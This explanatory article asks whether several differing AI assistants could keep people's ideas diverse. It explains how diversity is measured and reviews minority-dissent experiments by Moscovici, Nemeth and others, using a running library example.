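# Can several differing AI assistants keep people's ideas diverse? What research on minority dissent suggests

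## What does it mean for many people's ideas to stay diverse?

Collective diversity is how much the ideas that many people produce differ from one another. Innovation researchers care about it because a varied pool gives a firm or a scientific field more ideas to choose from and combine. The subject has become pressing since large numbers of people began asking AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for ideas, because people who take ideas from these assistants tend to end up with ideas more like one another's. This fall in collective diversity is usually called homogenisation.

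One suggested way to keep a population's ideas diverse is for people to use several AI assistants that differ from one another. Social psychology experiments on minority dissent, in which one or a few members of a group openly disagree with the view most of the group holds, offer some support for this. Hearing a dissenter can lead people to consider a problem from more sides. How far this supports using several assistants depends on what "diverse" means, and on who hears which views from whom.

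### Better ideas, narrower pool

Suppose four residents each propose a way to bring more people into the town library. Working alone, Amara suggests a chess night, Ben suggests author talks, Carla suggests a book van, and Dev suggests lockers where people can collect books after hours. A panel rates the ideas 4, 6, 5 and 4 out of ten. Then all four consult the same assistant. Amara and Ben now both propose a well-planned series of author talks, which the panel rates 7 and 8. Carla and Dev both propose a book van, and the panel rates each proposal 7.

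Every resident now has a better idea than before. But the council has two proposals to consider instead of four, and the chess night and the lockers are gone. Residents who looked only at their own work wouldn't notice the loss. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, describe quality as a property of a single idea, similarity as a property of a pair, and diversity as a property of a set. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, describe the result as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from a practice that depletes something they share.

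### Measuring the pool

The simplest measure is the number of distinct ideas, which here falls from four to two. Counting them requires a rule for when two ideas are the same, and Deng and colleagues use categories. They assign each fitness product one category for its field, one for the psychological need it serves and one for its form. For example, a coaching subscription for endurance and smart equipment for strength both appeal to a wish for progress. Together they cover five categories and two combinations of categories, and they differ on two of the three dimensions, field and form.

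A raw count gives the same weight to an idea that one person had as to an idea that ninety people had. The effective number of ideas corrects for this. It is *e* raised to the power of the Shannon entropy of the ideas' shares of the pool, a standard measure of how evenly those shares are distributed. Two ideas with equal shares give 2, while a three-to-one split gives about 1.75. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, applied this measure to 750 metaphors for time written by fifteen models. The metaphors contained 37 different comparisons, but four in five responses compared time to a river, and the effective number was only 6.2.

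Most large studies measure diversity with embeddings instead of sorting ideas by hand. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a language model computes from a text. Texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Mean pairwise distance is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of ideas in the pool.

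To illustrate the arithmetic, each idea can be given two invented numbers, the first for how much it concerns events and the second for how much it concerns access to books. The chess night is (1, 0), the author talks are (0.8, 0.6), the van is (0.6, 0.8) and the lockers are (0, 1). These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two ideas is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second. For the talks and the van, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The other five pairs give 0.80, 0.60, 0, 0.60 and 0.80. The six similarities average 0.63, so the mean pairwise distance is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

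Another common measure is similarity to the centre of the pool. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) compare each idea with the average of all the others. A higher mean similarity indicates a narrower pool. The chess night has a similarity of 0.50 to the average of the other three ideas, which is (0.47, 0.80). The lockers also score 0.50, the talks and the van score 0.98 each, and the mean is 0.74.

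| Pool | Distinct ideas | Mean pairwise distance | Mean similarity to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four residents working alone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| The same four with the assistant | 2 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Two chess nights and two sets of lockers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The assistant narrowed the pool on every measure. The last row contains half as many ideas as the first, yet it scores as more diverse on both embedding measures because its two ideas lie so far apart. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate three things that a single score combines: variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly items fall among them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). They built collections in which only one of the three changed at a time, and checked whether 21 measures ranked the collections correctly. Mean pairwise distance did well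 on simulated points, but its correlation with the correct order fell by about half on real sentences from Wikipedia, and its performance also varied with the choice of embedding model. They advise against using it. Much of the research on AI and ideas still relies on it, so a result that holds on several measures deserves more trust than one that holds on a single score.

A similarity score also means little without a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to unrelated prompts had a typical similarity of about 0.11, while responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas scored 0.70 to 0.72. Real embeddings would never give a chess night and book lockers a similarity of zero, because both texts are about getting people into a library.

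Embedding similarity can also reflect wording rather than substance. Deng and colleagues give the example of two people who both recommended eating more fruit, in different words, and whose ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app, although these shared features arguably do make the products alike. In their data, embeddings and categories put humans and models in the same order, but the gap looked two to three times as large with embeddings. To test whether wording explained the gap in their own study, Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase every human and AI idea. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the gap remained, so phrasing alone seems to explain little of it, although rephrasing would not remove a shared feature such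 as a companion app.

*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested embeddings by asking twelve engineers which of two variants of a product idea was closer to the original. Embeddings agreed with the engineers' majority choice 51 to 56 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A method that first broke each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation agreed 87 per cent of the time. When both variants changed the implementation and only one kept the core mechanism, embeddings chose correctly in at least 94 per cent of cases. When both kept the mechanism and differed in a detail, embeddings were right less than 15 per cent of the time. On what should have been the easiest comparisons, they were right only 60 per cent of the time. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) is more favourable, citing earlier studies in which distance from the centre of the pool matched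 human judgments of diversity well. On balance, embeddings look usable for detecting a broad shift in what people propose, but much less so for measuring its exact size or telling whether two similar proposals are the same.

### When diversity is worth having

The first argument for diversity is that it improves the search for good ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues treat each new product idea as a draw from a distribution of quality. A firm can discard the bad draws, so only the best one matters, and it improves with the number of draws, their average quality and their variance. Ten versions of the same idea are closer to one draw than to ten. Deng and colleagues add that selection and refinement come after idea generation, so they cannot supply a direction that nobody proposed.

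But diversity helps the search for good ideas only if a narrower pool would miss some of them. The GPT-4 ideas that Terwiesch and colleagues collected were less diverse than students' ideas, yet they were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by customers' stated intention to buy. The student ideas least similar to anything GPT-4 had proposed tended to appeal to customers less.

Variety also matters because people can combine ideas, so an odd idea can be valuable even if it isn't good by itself. Dong and Yakura describe a varied pool as the raw material for new combinations. For example, a van and a chess night can be combined into a travelling chess club, which couldn't happen if both ideas were for a van. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue more broadly in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that differences in perspective and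 ways of reasoning sustain a society's ability to solve problems and adapt.

People sometimes need to converge. Drivers should all keep to the same side of the road, and a library needs one set of opening hours. When a question has one right answer, disagreement partly reflects how many people are wrong. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found something similar in language models. On a set of short programming problems, only 38 per cent of the diversity that a model lost in training was lost among correct answers, and the rest came from the removal of wrong ones. On tasks that tested whether the model followed instructions, the share lost among correct answers was 83 per cent. Even in open-ended work, a group must eventually settle on something. Dong and Yakura point to research on "transient diversity", a stock of independently produced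 candidates that lasts long enough for the group to explore them before it agrees.

### Where an assistant's answers come from

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust a language model's billions of numbers until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes in its documentation that a model fresh from this stage is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it example answers, then training it further to favour answers that people prefer or that an automatic check marks as correct.

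Both pretraining and post-training can narrow the range of a model's answers. Sourati and colleagues observe that next-word prediction favours common continuations over rare ones. Deng and colleagues contrast this with a human population, where different people know different things. A birdwatcher and a software engineer, for example, draw on different knowledge when asked to suggest a fitness product. A model blends the writing of millions of people into one distribution, and post-training then pushes it towards answers that suit the average rater. Karouzos and colleagues measured the change in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. They drew sixteen answers to each prompt, and the mean pairwise distance among them fell from 0.32 before post-training to 0.12 and 0.11 in two finished versions.

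Developers can vary a single model's answers through its sampling temperature. The model gives each possible next word a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If two words have chances of 80 and 20 per cent at a temperature of 1, they have 94 and 6 per cent at 0.5, and 67 and 33 per cent at 2. Higher temperatures therefore give unlikely words a better chance, but the gains in diversity are modest. Terwiesch and colleagues found that raising the temperature of GPT-4o from 0 to 1 increased the mean pairwise distance between its product ideas from 0.62 to 0.68, compared with 0.77 for students' ideas. Dong and Yakura found that about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish at a temperature of 2. Some companies have withdrawn the setting. Anthropic's interface for developers, for example, accepts only the value 1.0 on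 models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Real Python, a programming tutorial site.

Temperature changes how often a model's less likely words appear, but not how words are ranked by likelihood. A model with different training data and post-training could have a different ranking, which is why using several assistants is appealing.

### Exposure and spread

Several assistants could help in two different ways. One is exposure, where one person sees several differing views or ideas. The other is spread, where different people use different assistants, and each person may see only one assistant's ideas.

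One assistant might always recommend author talks to the library's four residents, and another might always recommend lockers. If all four use the first assistant, the pool holds one idea. If two of them switch to the second, it holds two. This is spread, which adds ideas to the pool without anyone thinking more widely. If all four consult both assistants instead, Carla might combine the two suggestions, and Amara might find the contrast irritating enough to come up with something else. Either would add an idea to the pool. But all four might also compare the suggestions, agree that the talks are better and propose those. Each resident would then have considered more options than under spread, but the pool would hold only one idea.

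So each person's thinking can broaden while the pool narrows, or the reverse. Deng and colleagues draw a related distinction in their measurements. They use the first idea from each person or session to measure how far apart different sources start, and the rate at which new categories appear within a session to measure how widely each source explores. Spread acts on the differences between people, while exposure acts on each person's own thinking and affects the pool only through that.

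Research on minority dissent is directly relevant only to exposure. In a dissent experiment, a person hears a view that contradicts the majority's, and the researchers record what that person then thinks or proposes. Under spread, this encounter never happens, because a resident who has only ever asked one assistant has met no disagreement, even if a neighbour's assistant would have contradicted every word. Whether spread widens the pool of ideas depends on how much the assistants differ and whether people keep using different ones. Even exposure matches the experiments only loosely, since two assistants that offer different suggestions in separate windows have not openly disagreed with anybody.

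## What did the experiments on minority dissent find?

In the 1950s and 1960s, social psychologists who studied influence mostly asked how a group gets its members to conform. Solomon Asch, for example, showed that people will sometimes side with a majority whose answer is plainly wrong. Serge Moscovici, a psychologist in Paris, asked how a minority can change the majority's views. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) traces his interest to the history of science, in which people with no authority or credibility have sometimes convinced everyone else.

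### Moscovici's blue slides

In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed blue slides of varying brightness to groups of six people and asked each person to name the colour aloud. Two people in each group were confederates, who worked for the experimenters and called the slides green. Each group had first taken a colour vision test, which everyone passed, so the other four couldn't blame the green answers on colour blindness. According to tutor2u, a website for students, the study used 172 women and 36 slides.

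When the confederates said "green" every time, the participants said it in 8.42 per cent of their answers, or about three slides in 36. In a control condition without confederates, the figure was 0.25 per cent. Confederates who said "green" for only two-thirds of the slides had almost no effect (1.25 per cent). Moscovici concluded that a minority has to be consistent to have influence. In 1974 Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki found that a minority can be consistent without repeating one answer. Confederates who said "green" to bright slides and "green-blue" to dim ones won more agreement than those who said "green" throughout.

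After the group session, each participant took another colour test alone, with colours running from clearly blue to clearly green. Those who had sat with consistent confederates began saying "green" earlier in the series than the control group. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, add that this happened more among participants who had never said "green" in front of the others.

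Moscovici and Lage compared minorities with majorities in 1976. Participants who faced a consistent majority of four confederates called the slides green 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those who faced a consistent minority of two. But in the private test afterwards, only people who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group.

Moscovici called this private change conversion. He argued that people who disagree with a majority mostly compare their answers with the majority's. They wonder why they don't see what the others see and may give way in public, but they hardly look at the slide again. People who disagree with a minority are reluctant to join it because they would then be deviant too. But if the minority persists, they start checking whether it could be right, and in trying to see what it sees, they partly come to share its view.

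In the private colour test, participants may have used the word "green" more simply because they had heard it many times. Moscovici and Personnaz therefore asked participants about afterimages instead. Someone who stares at a colour and then looks at a white screen briefly sees its complement, which is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. The participants didn't know this, so a change in the afterimages they reported would suggest a change in what they saw.

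In the first of two experiments, 46 female students at the University of Paris judged the colour of a blue slide alongside a confederate who called it green. The experimenter told some that 18.2 per cent of earlier participants had agreed with the confederate, and told others that 81.8 per cent had. A control group answered in private and heard nothing about earlier participants. Reported afterimages shifted towards red-purple only among those who believed the confederate held a minority view. The second experiment, with 14 people in each condition, found the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (yellow) to 9 (purple), the average rose from 5.10 to 6.59 in the minority condition and fell from 5.06 to 4.71 in the majority condition. Moscovici and Personnaz still described the effect as "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

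Two replications in the same issue of the journal justified their caution. Doms and Van Avermaet found that afterimages shifted after disagreement with a majority as well as a minority. Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980), in *The influence of the minority on perception*, failed to replicate the result and saw the shift only in participants who had become suspicious of the experiment. Attention could explain both findings, because the original slide let through a good deal of green light, and anyone who looked harder at it, for whatever reason, might have seen more green.

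Martin (1995), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, used a pure blue slide to test whether people were simply looking harder. If they were, their afterimages should now move the other way, towards the complement of blue. The afterimages did move that way after disagreement with a majority or a minority, but didn't move in a control group. A strange answer from anybody seems to make people look more closely, and little evidence remains that minorities in particular change how people see colours.

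The broader idea that minorities influence people's private opinions has more support. In 1994, Wood and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that minorities generally change private and indirectly measured opinions more than public ones. But majorities changed private opinions too, which Moscovici's theory didn't allow for.

### Nemeth's change of question

Most of this research measured a minority's success by whether other people moved towards its position. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley who had written with Moscovici in the 1970s, thought this too narrow. In *Differential Contributions of Majority and Minority Influence* (1986), Nemeth asked how disagreement changes the way people think about an issue, whether or not they side with the dissenter. This question is more useful for keeping ideas diverse, since a minority that wins may only replace one shared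 view with another.

According to her theory, people who find that most of their group disagrees with them tend to assume the group is right, and they may also fear its disapproval. Both thoughts are stressful, and stress narrows attention. So when they look at the problem again, they take the majority's perspective and try to decide between its answer and their own. They often adopt the majority's answer, and they don't look for a third.

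If only one or two people disagree with a person, she tends to assume that they are wrong, and she has little to fear from them. She may ignore them at first, but if they persist, she begins to re-examine the issue. Because she is under less stress and doesn't presume that the dissenters are right, she can look beyond their answer to other aspects of the problem. She may then find a solution that nobody has proposed, so dissenters can improve other people's thinking even when they are wrong.

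Moscovici also believed that minorities make people think, but he and Nemeth disagreed about what people think about. Suppose that three of the library's residents want author talks and Dev keeps arguing for lockers. Moscovici would expect the others to weigh the arguments for and against lockers, and perhaps come to favor them privately. Nemeth would expect them to reconsider why people don't come to the library, and somebody might suggest longer opening hours. She thought people were more likely to focus on the other side's proposal when that side was the majority.

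The evidence for the theory's claims about stress is thin. In a later experiment by Nemeth, participants who learned that a majority disagreed with them reported feeling more challenged than those who learned that a minority did, as she would expect. In the first afterimage experiment, however, participants felt surer of themselves when they faced a majority, although the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

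### Hidden figures, word associations and letter strings

In *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) showed groups of six people a simple shape and six complicated drawings, and asked each person to name every drawing that contained the shape. Three drawings contained it, one fairly obvious and two hard to spot. Each group included either four confederates, who formed a majority, or two, who formed a minority. The confederates always named the obvious drawing and one harder one, which in half of the conditions did not contain the shape.

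Participants who faced a majority more often gave exactly the same two answers as the confederates, while those who faced a minority more often named drawings the confederates hadn't mentioned. These additional answers tended to be correct, so participants weren't just guessing more or trying to be different. The pattern was the same whether or not the confederates were right, and this result fits Nemeth's theory best. Merely adopting a minority's view can't explain how people find a drawing that the minority never named.

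In *Originality of Word Associations as a Function of Majority vs. Minority Influence* (1985), Nemeth and Kwan had participants hear either a majority or a minority call blue stimuli green. Participants then gave the words that "blue" and "green" brought to mind. Nemeth and Kwan counted these associations and scored the originality of each by how rarely people in general give it. For "blue", for example, "jazz" would score higher than the common answer "sky".

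People in the minority condition gave more associations, and more original ones, than people in the majority condition or a control group. After their first association, people in the majority condition gave more conventional answers than the control group. *Minority Influence, Attitude Change, and Divergent Thinking*, a doctoral dissertation (Smith, 1996), separates two components of divergent thinking, fluency (having many ideas) and flexibility (having ideas of different kinds). The number of associations measures fluency. Rarity is related to flexibility but isn't the same, because a person could list ten obscure jazz musicians, and those answers would be rare but all of one kind.

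In a 1987 study of how people search for answers, Nemeth and Kwan showed participants strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed. Everyone read the capitals from left to right and answered "now". Participants then learned that either a majority or a minority of their group had repeatedly noticed the word spelled backwards, "won". Finally, they had to find as many words as possible in a new series of strings.

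The same three letters also make "own" when read in a mixed order. People who had learned of a minority used all three strategies (forwards, backwards and mixed) and found the most words. People who had learned of a majority found more words by reading backwards, as the majority had, but fewer with the other two strategies, and their total was no higher than a control group's. Of Nemeth's early experiments, this one shows convergent and divergent thinking most clearly, because it recorded how people found words as well as how many they found.

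### The recall experiment from a participant's seat

In *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information*, Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues (1990) tested whether dissent affects memory. Their first experiment had 66 participants, all women from an introductory psychology course.

A participant sits with three other students and hears three lists of fourteen words on tape. For each list, she writes down the first category she notices. Each list begins and ends with two fruits and has a few birds, tools and pieces of furniture in the middle, so she writes "fruits". The experimenter then reports that on every list, three people in the group noticed fruits and one noticed birds.

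The experimenter has invented the person who noticed the birds, and nobody discusses or defends that response. Next, the tape plays all 42 words in a random order, and the participant writes down as many as she can remember. She then hears 30 new words, from categories such as gems and professions, and does the same. Finally, she fills in a short questionnaire about her mood and impressions, and the experimenter explains what the study was about.

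Other participants went through the same steps except for the report. Some learned that three people had noticed birds, which left them in a minority of one. Others received a report about the first list only, and a control group received no report.

| Report about the group | Original 42 words recalled | New 30 words recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One person noticed birds, on all three lists | 60% | 63% |
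| One person noticed birds, on the first list | 54% | 62% |
| No report | 48% | 54% |
| Three people noticed birds, on the first list | 51% | 56% |
| Three people noticed birds, on all three lists | 39% | 51% |

Participants who had learned of the persistent minority recalled about 25 of the original 42 words, compared with about 20 in the control group and about 16 among those who had learned of a persistent majority. That is a large effect for three brief reports about strangers. Recall of birds, the dissenter's category, was 20 percentage points higher than in the control group, and recall of the four categories that nobody had mentioned was 15 points higher. This gives both theories some support, since the dissenter's category gained most but the rest of the list gained too.

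Nemeth and colleagues concluded that dissent must persist to have this effect. The results for the original words support this conclusion, since a single report made no reliable difference. But on the new words, people who had received one report of a minority did almost as well as those who had received three.

A second experiment, with 91 women, tested a rival explanation. A participant who learns that one person disagrees with her also learns that two others agree, and this reassurance might improve memory. So Nemeth and colleagues told one group that everybody had noticed fruits. These participants recalled slightly less than people who had received no report, which counts against reassurance as the cause. Recall was reliably better than in the control group only when the dissenter noticed birds every time, but not when she switched to tools or joined the majority on the second list.

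However, the benefit was only a third as large this time. Participants recalled 50 per cent of the original words with a persistent minority and 46 per cent in the control group. The overall difference between conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The difference between the persistent minority and control groups was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Each experiment averaged fewer than twenty people per condition, and effect sizes can vary a lot between experiments that small. Together, the two results make some benefit to memory plausible, but they don't establish how large it is.

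### Tests on other tasks

Moscovici's theory predicts that people who read a minority's case will produce more arguments for and against the minority's position, whereas Nemeth's predicts that their arguments will be more varied and original. Martin (1996) tested both predictions in two studies, reported in *Minority influence and argument generation*. Participants read a text that presented a minority's view and then had a fixed time to write down arguments on the issue.

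They did not write more arguments than a control group in either study, but their arguments ranged more widely than those in the text, and independent judges rated them as more original. In the second study, some participants first spent 45 minutes in a dark, soundproof room, which Martin expected to reduce their mental effort. Their arguments covered a narrower range and stayed closer to the text. The wider range therefore seems to depend on effort, and a tired or distracted reader may get less out of a dissenting view. Martin's results favour Nemeth's account over Moscovici's, but they differ from those of Nemeth's word-association experiment, in which a minority increased both the number and the originality of responses.

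Problem-solving studies have given Nemeth partial support. Martin and Hewstone (1999), in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, had participants read a problem with one of three solutions, then solve a second problem with a similar structure. As Nemeth would predict, participants were more likely to find the best solution to the second problem when a minority had endorsed the solution they read, whichever of the three it was. She would also predict that people copy a majority's solution to the new problem, but participants were no more likely to copy a majority's solution than a minority's. Legrenzi, Butera and colleagues (1991), in *Majority and minority influence in inductive reasoning*, found both predicted effects among 93 students, who thought more convergently after majority influence and more divergently after minority influence.

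Smith also describes a study she ran with Tindale and Dugoni, in which groups of five talked freely about whether English should be the official language of the United States. Some groups were unanimous, and others contained one or two people who disagreed with the rest. Afterwards, each person alone listed their thoughts about the language question and about same-sex marriage, which the group hadn't discussed. People from the divided groups listed more thoughts on both issues.

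But people in divided groups had also heard more points to write down, so the researchers compared each list with a transcript of the conversation and kept only the thoughts that nobody had voiced. On the language question, people from divided groups had more of these new thoughts in favour of their own position, but no more against it. They seem to have put at least some of their extra effort into defending what they already believed. People can produce many new arguments this way without becoming more open to a different conclusion.

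Nemeth's claims about majorities have met more resistance. In 1986 she wrote that exposure to persistent majority views leads to "unreflective acceptance". Mackie published four experiments the following year that suggest otherwise. American students heard a recorded debate about military policy and then learned which side most students supported. Those who disagreed with the majority changed their minds more than those who disagreed with a minority. The change was still present a week later and was associated with more thought about the majority's arguments. By 1990, Nemeth and colleagues were writing that majorities also prompt active thought, though of a narrower kind, and this version fits Mackie's results better. *Differential processing and attitude change following majority versus minority arguments* (1996), an experiment with 86 high school students, likewise found that both majority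 and minority support prompted thought, and its results only partly confirmed the predictions about convergent and divergent thinking.

Martin and Hewstone suggested in 2003 that whether people think harder about a majority's message or a minority's depends on the topic. They found that people thought harder about a majority's message when it argued for something against their own interests, and harder about a minority's message when it didn't. In *Majority and minority influence* (1996), de Vries, de Dreu and colleagues argue that people think carefully about a minority's message only when they can't easily ignore it. Most minority opinions in everyday life are easy to ignore. A dissenter who repeats herself is harder to ignore, which would help explain why consistency so often appears as a condition for minority influence.

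None of these studies by other researchers exactly repeated the hidden-figures, letter-string or recall experiments. They tested the theory on new tasks, so their mixed results are better evidence of how far the theory extends than of whether the original effects were real. *Minority Influence Theory*, a later summary of this work from Nemeth's side, calls the benefits of dissent "repeatedly documented". That is fair for the claim that a persistent minority can widen an individual's thinking, which now has support from several tasks, but it would be too strong for the claim that majorities reliably narrow it.

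### Individual thinking and the pool of ideas

Most of these experiments measured what one person thought or produced after encountering dissent. The researchers compared each participant's answers with the correct ones, with a list of common responses or with the arguments the participant had just read. They seldom measured how much participants' answers differed from one another, although collective diversity depends on those differences.

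In some of the tasks, better individual performance would make people more alike. If two people each remember a random 48 per cent of a list, about 32 per cent of the words that either remembers will be remembered by both. If each remembers 60 per cent, the overlap rises to 43 per cent. A dozen people who each remembered a random 48 per cent would almost certainly cover all 42 words together, so better recall would add nothing to the group's total. In the hidden-figures task, a group in which everyone sees only the obvious drawing becomes more varied when a few people spot the others, then uniform again once everyone has found all three.

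Word associations are closer to the ideas people ask an assistant for, because they have no correct answer. But rarity was measured against the general population rather than the other people in the experiment. If ten participants all answered "jazz" to the word "blue", each could score as original even though the group produced only one idea. Everyone in the minority condition had heard the same dissent, so it quite possibly pushed their answers in the same direction.

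In *Social influence*, Mucchi-Faina, Maass and Volpato (1991) report the nearest thing to a test with practical ideas. In two experiments, they asked 150 Italian undergraduates in Perugia how to promote the city's international image. They varied whether the proposals that students first saw came from a majority or a minority, and whether they were original or conventional. Students who saw an original minority proposal beside a conventional majority one produced a wider range of proposals, and more original ones, than students who saw two conventional proposals or a majority proposal alone. As with the library's residents, though, the students' combined ideas might not have become more diverse even if each student's did.

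When the majority's proposal was as original as the minority's, most of the benefit disappeared. According to an early account of the research, which Nemeth and colleagues summarise, students in this situation made fewer proposals, most of them conventional. An unusual idea seems to have helped because it contrasted with an ordinary one, and adding a second unusual idea didn't help further. This suggests that showing people more varied ideas won't always lead them to think of more varied ideas themselves.

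## When does dissent widen thinking, and when does it fail?

Nearly all the dissenters in Nemeth's early experiments were confederates or made up, but participants believed they were sincere. Organisations that want the benefits of disagreement often do without that apparent sincerity and appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against whatever the group prefers. The Catholic Church had one from 1587 to 1983 to argue against each candidate for sainthood. These groups hope to get the objections without the friction of having a member who actually disagrees.

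### Assigned and authentic dissent

Nemeth doubted that this would work, and in 1998 she and three graduate students began to test it. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, with Connell, Rogers and Brown, each participant sat at a table with three other people, behind partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight options that ranged from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000.

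The researchers had written the other members' messages in advance. In one condition, all three members agreed with the participant. In the other two conditions, one member argued for high compensation, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers separated each person's own thoughts from paraphrases of the discussion, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced the authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. They seem to have put their effort into defending their view, although a devil's advocate is supposed to make people look for flaws in it.

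People may discount a devil's advocate because they don't know what she really thinks. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one kind privately agreed with the majority and that another believed what she was arguing, but they weren't told what the third believed. Each group discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with the same scripted objections in every condition, and then participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference, but participants who had faced an authentic dissenter produced more solutions than the rest, and more creative ones.

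The devil's advocate who believed her own case is the most informative of the three. She used the same words as the authentic dissenter and held the same opinion, and everybody knew she held it. She differed only in that the experimenter had asked her to speak. A lack of conviction therefore can't explain why she had less effect, but something about the request seems to. Nemeth suggests that a person who plays a role shows no courage, and that others engage with her differently because they can't hope to change her mind. Nemeth arrived at these explanations after seeing the results, and the experiments didn't test them.

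Researchers in Germany also found authentic dissent more effective than a devil's advocate, though a devil's advocate helped too. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that real disagreement among members did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that a devil's advocate also reduces the bias, but by less. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that groups with both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing course of action.

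Two research groups therefore agree that authentic dissent works better than a devil's advocate. The stronger claim, that a devil's advocate achieves nothing or makes people more stubborn, rests on Nemeth's experiments. The measures used may explain some of the difference in findings, since a group can search for information more fairly without any member having a new idea.

### Persistence

Most of the evidence that dissenters must be consistent concerns persuasion, as in Moscovici's blue-slide experiment. But Smith points out that consistency also helps majorities persuade people, so it can't by itself explain why a minority would affect thinking differently from a majority.

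The best evidence that dissent widens thinking is still the pair of recall experiments, which is a narrow base. Persistent dissent also isn't enough. The devil's advocates in Nemeth's second experiment kept objecting for eight rounds and had no measurable effect on the number or quality of solutions.

A dissenter's persistence may matter mainly as a sign of sincerity. Someone who sticks to an unpopular view when she could easily drop it probably believes it. But listeners who know that a dissenter is following instructions can't draw that conclusion, however long the dissenter persists.

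### Having a position to defend

Authentic dissent can also make people defensive. Smith, Tindale and Dugoni studied discussion groups in which people's extra new arguments about the official language supported their own side. Nemeth found much the same with a devil's advocate.

On same-sex marriage, which the groups hadn't discussed, the pattern reversed. People from divided groups listed more thoughts against their own position than people from unanimous groups did, but no more in favour of it. Smith suspected that they had concentrated on defending their views on the first topic because they had to do so in front of others. She cites a 1991 study by Levine in which people who expected to meet others from a majority or minority wrote more arguments for their own side than people who didn't expect to meet anyone.

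If Smith is right, the benefits of an argument may be clearest when people think about a different subject. Suppose Dev argues for book lockers at a library meeting. Carla, who has publicly backed author talks, might go home with six new reasons for author talks but think more freely about where to put the new bus stop. However, the comparison involves only two topics, which differ in more ways than whether the group discussed them.

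Smith also noticed that in her study and others like it, the dissenting minority was the main source of opposing arguments. The extra thoughts could therefore have come from meeting a minority or simply from hearing the other side. To separate these explanations, researchers need groups in which people disagree but nobody is outnumbered.

### Wrong dissenters in real discussions

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that included such groups and is also the clearest test of whether a dissenter who is wrong can help. Groups of three chose among four job candidates. In a hidden profile, the members together have enough information to find the best option, but none of them can find it alone.

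For example, three residents might be choosing a new librarian. All three know the same two good things about Ms Hill, and each knows a different good thing about Ms Okafor. Each resident prefers Ms Hill by two points to one, but if they pool what they know, Ms Okafor wins by three to two. Unanimous groups often fail to share what they know because everyone agrees at the start and there seems to be nothing to discuss. In the experiment, one unanimous group exchanged preferences and made its choice without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

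| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three members favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups whose members disagreed made better decisions than unanimous groups, even when no member initially favoured the best candidate. They discussed more of the available information (71 per cent, against 54 per cent in unanimous groups), repeated it more often and talked for about 70 per cent longer. The disagreeing groups in which nobody favoured the best candidate also said more about that candidate than unanimous groups did, and this statistically accounted for their better decisions.

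The number of people on each side made no difference to the decisions. Groups with one dissenter chose correctly 44 per cent of the time, and groups in which all three members preferred different candidates did so 43 per cent of the time. For this kind of task, then, the answer to Smith's question is that people benefited from disagreement whether or not it came from a minority.

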